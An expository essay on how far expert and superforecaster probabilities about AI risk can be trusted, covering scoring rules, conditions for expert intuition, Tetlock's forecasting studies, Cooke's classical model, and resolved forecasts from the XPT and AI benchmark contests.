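# Expert calibration on AI safety questions with little decisive evidence

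## Calibration and questions without decisive evidence

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. People who work on AI safety state many of their views as probabilities, and some hope these numbers will guide policy. It is hard to tell whether the numbers deserve trust, because many of the questions will have no answer for decades and some will never have one.

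One such question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute put it to participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 169 participants spent months forecasting long-term risks and trying to change each other's minds. Some were domain experts, and the others were superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier tournaments on mostly short-range political and economic questions. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert gave a probability of 3%, and the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, with an upper quartile of 1% and a lower quartile too small to distinguish from zero on the chart. The AI experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower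 quartile.

Individuals outside the tournament disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as 99%, and that of Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, as effectively zero.

One of these answers might be more reliable than another if it comes from someone who knows more about AI, has a better record on other forecasts, or reasons better in general. Researchers can test whether these traits help only on questions whose answers become known, and the extinction question is not one of them. It is also evidence-poor, meaning that no available data or accepted method settles the answer, so people judge it mainly by argument and analogy.

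There can be good evidence about how likely an event is even if it is rare. No asteroid has ever ended a civilisation, but scientists can estimate the chance that one will. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and can work out roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor, who give this example, see no comparable basis for estimates about AI, because they find neither a reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to count from) nor a theory to calculate with. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They concede that choosing a reference class always involves some intuition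 and that AI differs from other cases in degree. Since a weak analogy is still some evidence, the remaining dispute is about how much it should change a forecaster's estimate.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

For questions that are eventually answered, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

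The squaring has a purpose. Let p be the probability that a forecaster believes and q the one she states. By her own lights, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She controls only the first term on the right, and it is zero when q = p, so her best policy is to state what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If she believes 70%, saying 70% gives her an expected score of 0.21, and saying 90% gives her a worse 0.25. The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule, because she would expect an error of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would gain by exaggerating.

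Narayanan and Kapoor raise a doubt about another proper rule, the logarithmic score. It imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gave 0% to an event that happens, and they infer that a forecaster with only a vague estimate should report the higher end of her range. That inference is hasty, because a proper rule rewards her for reporting the average of the range, weighted by how plausible she finds each value. If 10% and 0.1% seem equally plausible to her, the average is about 5%, which is fifty times the lower figure but does not exaggerate what she believes.

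A Brier score mixes two qualities, and a small example separates them. A forecaster answers twenty questions. To ten she gives 80%, and six of those events happen; to the other ten she gives 20%, and two happen. The squared errors add up to 2.8 on the first ten and 1.6 on the rest, so her Brier score is 4.4 / 20 = 0.22. The same score breaks into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

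0.22 = 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24

Calibration error is the mean squared gap between the probabilities she gave and how often the events happened. The gap is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on half the questions and zero on the other half, so the error is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. (Statisticians call it "resolution", but forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its outcome becomes known.) Eight of the twenty events happened, a rate of 40%. The rates in her two groups were 60% and 20%, each 0.2 away from the overall rate, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Outcome uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and depends only on the events.

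Someone who says 40% to all twenty questions has perfect calibration and zero discrimination, so he scores 0.24, slightly worse than the forecaster whose 80% was too high. A person can be well calibrated by knowing only the base rate, but nobody knows the base rate for extinction from AI.

### Why one outcome says so little

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single event cannot reveal it. Suppose an expert gives a 3% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a superforecaster gives 0.38%. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives, the expert's Brier penalty will be 0.0009 and the superforecaster's about 0.00001. The outcome will favour the superforecaster by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, because the expert gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecaster gave it 99.6%.

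The set also has to be large. Take a forecaster whose 5% events really happen 10% of the time, so that she understates the danger by half. To catch her, a tester needs resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcome is now known, and they must be independent of each other. With the conventional settings (a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the error), the normal approximation gives

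n = [(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05]² ≈ 185

Over 185 questions, a forecaster whose 5% events happen 10% of the time would see eighteen or nineteen events, while a calibrated forecaster would see about nine. Smaller probabilities require more questions, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 980. Large errors in the middle of the scale take fewer to detect. If a forecaster's 80% events happen 60% of the time, 36 questions are enough to show it, but the worked example has only ten. A calibrated forecaster who gave 80% to ten events would see six or fewer happen about 12% of the time by chance.

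Questions about AI are rarely independent. Twenty forecasts on twenty benchmarks may all depend on how fast AI progresses in general, in which case one surprise about that pace would throw them all off. The twenty outcomes therefore provide much less information about calibration than twenty independent outcomes would.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier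 score.

The figure of a trillion assumes that F and G forecast different events, so that luck in the draw of events swamps the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and the number under the Brier score would fall to roughly eighty thousand. A check confined to rare events needs even fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, there is reason to suspect that her figures are too high, because a true rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. A tester could therefore detect gross overestimates in principle, but nobody has 300 independent resolved questions about AI catastrophes, and a record on other rare events helps only if the skill carries over. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does. They argue that an excellent record of forecasting elections would give us no reason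 to believe a forecaster who predicted that aliens will land within a year.

### When the answers arrive

Some AI safety questions resolve within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports one round, which covered near-term progress on a benchmark from the evaluation group METR that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the next round, which included a question on whether the US, the UK or the EU would block or limit an AI system's first release to the public for safety reasons by 2030. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median forecast of 50%.

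Even on a question like this, the result depends a good deal on the wording. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the order as a "yes" because the models had already been released. A forecaster who had correctly judged that a government was ready to intervene would get no credit for it.

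Other questions can take decades to resolve. In the same round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The question could resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so the forecasts can be scored early only if the event happens. The extreme case is the question about extinction by 2100, since few of the people who answered it will be alive then.

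Some questions never resolve. The LEAP panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. At most one of those scenarios will happen, so at most one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. No observation can therefore test the fivefold difference between them, which a government would want to know before deciding whether to slow AI down.

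Questions of strategy raise the same problem. If a laboratory spends its safety budget on inspecting the inner workings of its models instead of testing their behaviour, nobody can observe whether testing would have lowered the risk more. Conceptual questions have no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, so people can weigh the arguments but cannot expect a later result to settle the matter. An example is how much the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived should count in thinking about AI more intelligent than humans.

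In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) proposed a way to make more claims about AI testable. They sorted predictions into timelines, scenarios, plans and general claims about the field, and tried to extract the verifiable part of each. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a particular logical statement about itself. Armstrong and Sotala replaced this with the claim that self-reference will cause problems in advanced AI that programmers will have to deal with. The replacement is testable and more likely to be true, but it is far weaker. A forecaster could build a good record on such claims without bringing Lucas's original argument any closer to being settled.

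### Conditions for expert skill

When nobody can score experts' answers, their judgment can still be assessed indirectly by asking whether they ever had a chance to become good at the task. The standard account comes from two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who settle on a workable plan without comparing options, and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to be predictable and an opportunity to learn its regularities.

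The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between cues a person could notice and what happens next. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker counts as regular because good bets pay off over many hands, even though any one of them may lose. Kahneman and Klein regard the future prices of individual stocks and long-term political events as effectively unpredictable. For politics, they rely on Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts.

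Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them himself. Feedback on a warning about AI could mislead in the opposite direction, since the person who gave the warning will look mistaken if it prompts precautions that work.

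Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had earlier argued that admirers and doubters of expertise disagreed because they studied different fields. According to Kahneman and Klein, he found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. The features that distinguished the fields with real expertise included predictable outcomes, experience, good feedback and material that does not change while the expert examines it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that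 expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

AI safety covers tasks at both ends of this range. A researcher who guesses whether a training method will work may find out within weeks, and she can do this many times a year. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores get slower feedback, but forecasters can learn from the trend. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 have had no feedback, and the systems in question do not exist yet. Armstrong and Sotala likewise called predicting when human-level AI will arrive a task unsuited to good expert performance. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeated their argument in terms close to Shanteau's, saying that feedback is unavailable and the material is dynamic.

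Armstrong and Sotala also drew on a set of 95 published timeline predictions, in which they found those of experts indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a mistake in how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and reported that both of them agreed. The finding therefore no longer supports the argument from task conditions, although that argument does not depend on it.

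Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable and much less so on signs of fraud. Confidence earned on one task can spread to another, and neither the expert nor the people who consult her can easily tell where her skill ends. Her sense of certainty does not help them, because people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. A detailed story about how AI will destroy humanity, or about why it will not, can produce that feeling.

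Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without explicit reasons. Much thinking about AI risk consists of explicit arguments whose premises anyone can inspect, and these arguments are no worse because the people making them have had no feedback. But choosing a probability based on an argument can still require intuition. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the written rationales from the XPT, they found that forecasters speculated about how AI might kill people without using quantitative models, especially when considering how likely a bad outcome is once powerful AI exists. Someone who says 3% rather than 0.3% after such reasoning has made an intuitive judgment on a task that meets neither condition.

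## Expert track records and calibration tests in other fields

For politics, Kahneman and Klein relied on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began asking experts for forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he scored 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged twelve years' experience in their field. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins explains that each question offered three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them.

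The political experts Philip Tetlock studied were overconfident. He says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that events they considered 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing, but slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, and that formal statistical models did best.

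How experts compare with random guessing depends on which questions they are asked. Writing at Econlib in 2007, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had deliberately left out "dumb questions", which experts would answer correctly and random guessers would not. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, did far worse than the experts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the popular summary of his book, that experts do no better than chance, but confirm that specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields. Caplan's objection is a weaker excuse for the experts' failure to beat extrapolation, because a rule that predicts no change would also get most of the easy questions right.

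Style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse ones, while qualifications, ideology and access to classified information did not. Tetlock described two styles, using names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs were far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, and as a group they did worse than chance. Collins reports that after surprises, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

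Averaging the forecasts within each group removed most of the gap in accuracy between hedgehogs and foxes, because hedgehogs with opposing theories made opposing mistakes. A panel whose members all hold the same theory would gain much less from averaging.

Foxes gave probabilities that added up to far more than 1 when a question was split into detailed scenarios, which matters for AI because people often forecast it by working through such scenarios. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the question into branches that combined election results, referendums and economic conditions. The experts' probabilities added up to 1 on the simple question, but across the branches they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

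Some hedgehogs defended their scores by saying that the questions covered too short a period for the trends they had identified to appear. But their theories contradicted each other, so only a few could be right about the long run.

### Superforecasters, training and teams

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a series of forecasting tournaments among five teams. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won. Each year its volunteers chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open, which rewarded people for updating promptly.

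After each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in small teams. If they had reached the top by luck alone, only about 2% of them would have finished there again. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that about 70% did, and that the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65. The new teams may explain part of this, since superforecasters could now share information with each other. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that selecting superforecasters improved accuracy by 25–40%.

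The evidence on training is cleaner because the project assigned it at random. The course took less than an hour and taught forecasters to start from base rates, average independent evidence, update in proportion to new information and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10–12% better than the control group's in the first two years and 6–7% better in the last two. Forecasters who had taken part in an earlier year did not do significantly better than newcomers. Working in teams helped more than the course did. Tetlock and Gardner report that in the first year teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone.

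In the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters recorded which principles from their training course they had used. Comparison with similar past events was the principle most clearly associated with accuracy, but such events are hard to find for an AI catastrophe. Each tournament lasted only about nine months, so the project's results provide little evidence about whether superforecasters keep their advantage over decades.

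### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Tetlock and colleagues have scored one small set of much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question and also whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock counted people as experts if they had made the subject a large part of their career or, in 1997, had written about it. The rest were highly educated generalists.

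The table gives the results for the 25-year forecasts. The numbers below the first row are Brier scores, so lower is better.

| | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed | 12% | 23% |
| Always forecasting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always forecasting the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecasts had an unfair advantage because they used the actual frequency of change, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997. Both experts and generalists still beat them. Experts did clearly better than generalists on nuclear status. For the countries that went nuclear within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72% and generalists 52%. For those that did not, experts had given an average of 9% and generalists 13%.

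Nearly all of the experts' advantage was in discrimination, meaning they were better at identifying which countries to worry about. Over the three time horizons combined, they scored 0.046 on discrimination and the generalists scored 0.023. The two groups were almost equally good at matching their probabilities to how often events occurred, with calibration errors of 0.002 for the experts and 0.003 for the generalists.

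Expertise gave no advantage in forecasting border changes at any time horizon. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that the difference comes from the underlying science, since engineers understand how to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand why borders change. If so, an AI expert's knowledge should help more in predicting what a system will be able to do than in predicting how governments and companies will respond to it.

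The nuclear result rests on only five changes among 42 cases. Those changes came from just three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both years' lists. The significance tests treat every combination of country, year and horizon as a separate case, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Forecasters also had only about a minute per country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. They rounded 65% of their answers down to zero, so the data cannot show whether anyone could tell a 3% risk from a 0.3% risk.

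Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period. They looked for things that change slowly, which they defined as changing in at least 5% but fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years. Experts on nuclear weapons could also work from known warning signs. They suggest that the answers to a few questions might reproduce most of these experts' forecasts, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions deter it. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable list of earlier cases, and the systems they are judging change within months.

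The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question much more like those about AI catastrophe. The proliferation experts' average estimate for the next 25 years was 11%, and everyone else's was 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there was a 28% chance that 25 years would pass without a nuclear weapon being used. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the experts would have had the worse Brier score, at 0.85 against 0.73.

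Experts and non-experts gave similar average probabilities of war over the next century, 40% and 42%. Beliefs about deterrence made a much larger difference. Forecasters who considered nuclear deterrence more robust gave lower probabilities of war, with a correlation of −0.77 over the full century. If forecasts of AI catastrophe followed a similar pattern, they would mostly reflect each forecaster's theory of how AI will behave, and a good record on other questions would not show whose theory was right.

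### Reputation as a guide

People who need an expert's advice seldom have decades of scored forecasts to consult, so they usually go by reputation. Reputation would have misled them in Tetlock's data. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand's summary that the better known and more frequently quoted the experts were, the less reliable their forecasts were. Tetlock argues that the media prefer guests who tell a confident story, and that these guests tend to be hedgehogs.

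In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman and colleagues (2011) asked groups of scientific experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on a set of questions, then scored everyone's answers. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their predictions were a poor guide to actual performance. Burgman and colleagues concluded that decision makers should consult broad groups, ask structured questions and give the experts feedback.

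The experts in that study estimated facts and quantities. A senior scientist who is no better at this than her juniors may still be better at designing experiments or spotting flaws in arguments. But if AI researchers agree that someone's judgment in their field deserves the most respect, that is weak evidence that the person's probabilities are accurate.

### Cooke's classical model

A tester can also measure an expert's accuracy directly before relying on them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, the classical model, which analysts have applied to risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. It mixes target questions, which the analysts want answered, with seed questions. The tester knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the expert does not know them.

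For each unknown quantity, the expert states three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. The three values create four intervals, and if she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them, in order, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

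Suppose an expert answers ten seeds with these results:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below her 5% value | 0.5 | 3 |
| Between her 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 2 |
| Between her 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 2 |
| Above her 95% value | 0.5 | 3 |

Six of the ten true values lie outside ranges that she expected to contain nine of them. To turn this into a score, let N be the number of seeds, s the observed share in each interval and p the expected share. The test statistic is

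2N × Σ s ln(s / p) = 20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45)] ≈ 15

For a calibrated expert answering independent seeds, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a value at least this high, here about 0.002. The approximation is rough with only ten seeds, but a calibrated expert would have six or more true values outside her 90% ranges only about once in 7,000 sets of ten, which also points to severe overconfidence. An expert whose true values fell 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four intervals would have a calibration score of about 0.83.

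An expert could get a good calibration score by stating ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also gives an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst sets a background range slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers and calculates the share of it, r, that lies in each of the expert's four intervals. The information score is Σ p ln(p / r), averaged over the questions. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, analysts measure the shares on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the background range is always 0 to 100, the overconfident expert always answers 40, 50 and 60, and her better-calibrated colleague always answers 10, 50 and 90. Her information score is then 1.15 and his is 0.04.

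An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off such as 0.05. The colleague in this example receives all of the weight with the cut-off and about 94% without it, even though his ranges are four times as wide. The analyst then combines the experts' probability distributions for each target question in proportion to their weights.

Ten seed questions can expose gross overconfidence but may miss the milder kind, which is more common. Tetlock's experts were right about 70% of the time when they were 90% sure. An expert whose 90% ranges were equally unreliable would miss about three true values in ten. If two true values fell below her ranges, three between the lower end and her median, four between her median and the upper end, and one above, her calibration score would be about 0.31. That is far above the cut-off, so she would pass.

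Early evaluations of the model found that its weighted combinations beat simple averages, but they often tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. Clemen (2008) raised this problem in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*. He left out each seed in turn, calculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the omitted seed. He found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Defenders of the model replied that this procedure is biased against it, because leaving out a seed raises the weight of the experts who answered that seed badly. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) split the seeds in every possible way across 62 studies and found that the model outperformed equal weights.

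Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 newer studies. They calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. On the product of calibration and information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The performance-weighted combinations scored higher because they were about twice as informative, meaning they gave narrower ranges, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high as those of the equally weighted ones. Someone who cares only about calibration would therefore do better to weight all the experts equally.

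These tests compare seeds only with other seeds, so they cannot show that an expert who does well on seeds will do well on the target questions, whose answers may never be known. Defenders reply that the analyst should choose seeds from the expert's own field that require similar reasoning, and that overconfidence on those is a reason to doubt the expert's other answers. They add that weighting experts equally also requires an assumption, that performance on the seeds is irrelevant. The reply is persuasive when a volcanologist answers seeds about past eruptions and a target question about the next one. It is weaker when the target is unlike anything the expert has seen. Even within world politics, expertise helped with only one of two topics, nuclear status and borders.

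### How much of this carries over to AI safety

According to Cato Unbound, weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best-calibrated groups that researchers have studied. Weather forecasters make explicit predictions and soon learn whether they were right. Beyond a week, their forecasts are little better than a coin toss, but they remain well calibrated because they know the limits of their knowledge. Good calibration therefore does not require predicting far ahead, though the forecasters needed constant feedback to learn those limits.

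Some AI safety researchers could get the same kind of practice. A tester could ask them for ranges for the results of experiments that are finished but unpublished, or for next quarter's benchmark scores, and score their answers within months. This would identify people who are grossly overconfident about current systems, and feedback might help them improve. The test would not produce weights for a question about extinction, because the standard classical model works with quantities that can take a range of values, and extinction either happens or does not.

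AI safety as a whole has more in common with the fields in which experts did badly. As in politics, competing schools explain the same events with different theories, and confident people get the most public attention. Tetlock's results are a reason to be wary of near-certain forecasts about AI derived from a single theory, whether they predict disaster or safety. But his results come mainly from forecasts of one to five years, and they concern how people think, so they cannot show which theory of AI is correct.

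Tetlock observes in the book's first chapter (online as Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*) that political disputes also depend on what would have happened under a different policy. He therefore set two standards for good judgment, that a person's beliefs should match the world and that they should be consistent with each other. Only the second standard can apply to a question that has no outcome.

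The long-range study includes a test of this kind. A forecaster who thinks the risk of nuclear war is a constant 1% a year, independent from one year to the next, should put the risk over a century at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues compared people's 10- and 25-year forecasts on nuclear status and borders with what their 5-year forecasts implied under this formula. The average gap was eight percentage points, and most people raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. They credit the proliferation experts with greater consistency, but the difference between experts and others was not significant in their regression. The same check would work today on forecasts of AI catastrophe. It could show that someone's 10-year and 100-year estimates are inconsistent, but not which one to change.

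## Forecasts of AI progress that have been resolved

Several sets of AI forecasts made since 2021 have now been resolved. Most concern benchmarks, which are sets of test problems that developers use to compare their systems. In the XPT, superforecasters and domain experts answered the same benchmark questions.

### The XPT and its first 38 outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they had a reason to share what they knew.

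By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

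Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that gives unlikely events no chance scores well until one occurs, so its success over three years without one is weak evidence that it predicts catastrophes better than forecasters do.

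The medians of the participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. Weak evidence suggests that the medians were also more accurate than forecasting no change, but they were not more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

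| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields had expected more change than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may help explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall.

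### What four surprises can prove

The AI results look like strong evidence in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

This is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the experts' probabilities fitted what happened. Someone who had thought each group equally likely to be right about AI progress would now be about 98% confident that the experts were right.

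But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the four results are independent, which results about AI rarely are. Suppose one forecaster gives fast AI progress a 10% chance and another gives it 25%. Both believe that fast progress would produce all four results and slow progress would produce none. They would then give each result 10% and 25%, close to the real averages of 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Multiplying the ratios would favour the second forecaster by 2.5⁴, or about 39 to 1. But they would also give 10% and 25% to all four results happening together, so the correct ratio is only 2.5 to 1. The XPT questions were probably less closely linked than this, but the evidence for the experts is still much weaker than 65 to 1.

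The surprises do not by themselves prove that anyone was miscalibrated. Even when forecasters are calibrated, some events they consider unlikely will happen, and anyone who looks through 38 results for surprises will probably find a few. These explanations are less convincing for the superforecasters than for the experts. The probability of all four results cannot exceed that of the least likely one, however closely they are linked, so it was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' forecasts and at most 8.6% by the experts'. This is a reason to suspect that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but all four errors could come from a single misjudgment about its pace.

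### Benchmark forecasts that were too low

Records from before and after the XPT help show whether this was bad luck. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had created MATH, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Hypermind's forecasters, who earn money for accuracy, predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

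The first forecasts were poor. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of their forecast distributions. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool it. The altered-image benchmark was the only one of the four that measured robustness, a property that matters for safety.

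The error on MATH was large partly because of luck. Google's model Minerva set the record of 50.3% on the day the question closed, and the previous best score was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The longer-range forecasts were still too low. The contestants expected a score just above 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and Minerva reached that level three years early. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

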